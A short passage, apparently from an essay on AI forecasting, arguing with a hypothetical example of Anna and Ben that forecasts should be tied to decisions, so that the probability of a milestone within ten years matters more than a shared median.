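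*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* criticizes forecasters for rarely connecting their questions about AI to a decision like this one. If Anna and Ben had done so, they would have seen that their shared median was almost irrelevant. With these payoffs, the choice changes when the probability of the milestone arriving within ten years passes about 75%, so they should be arguing about that probability.
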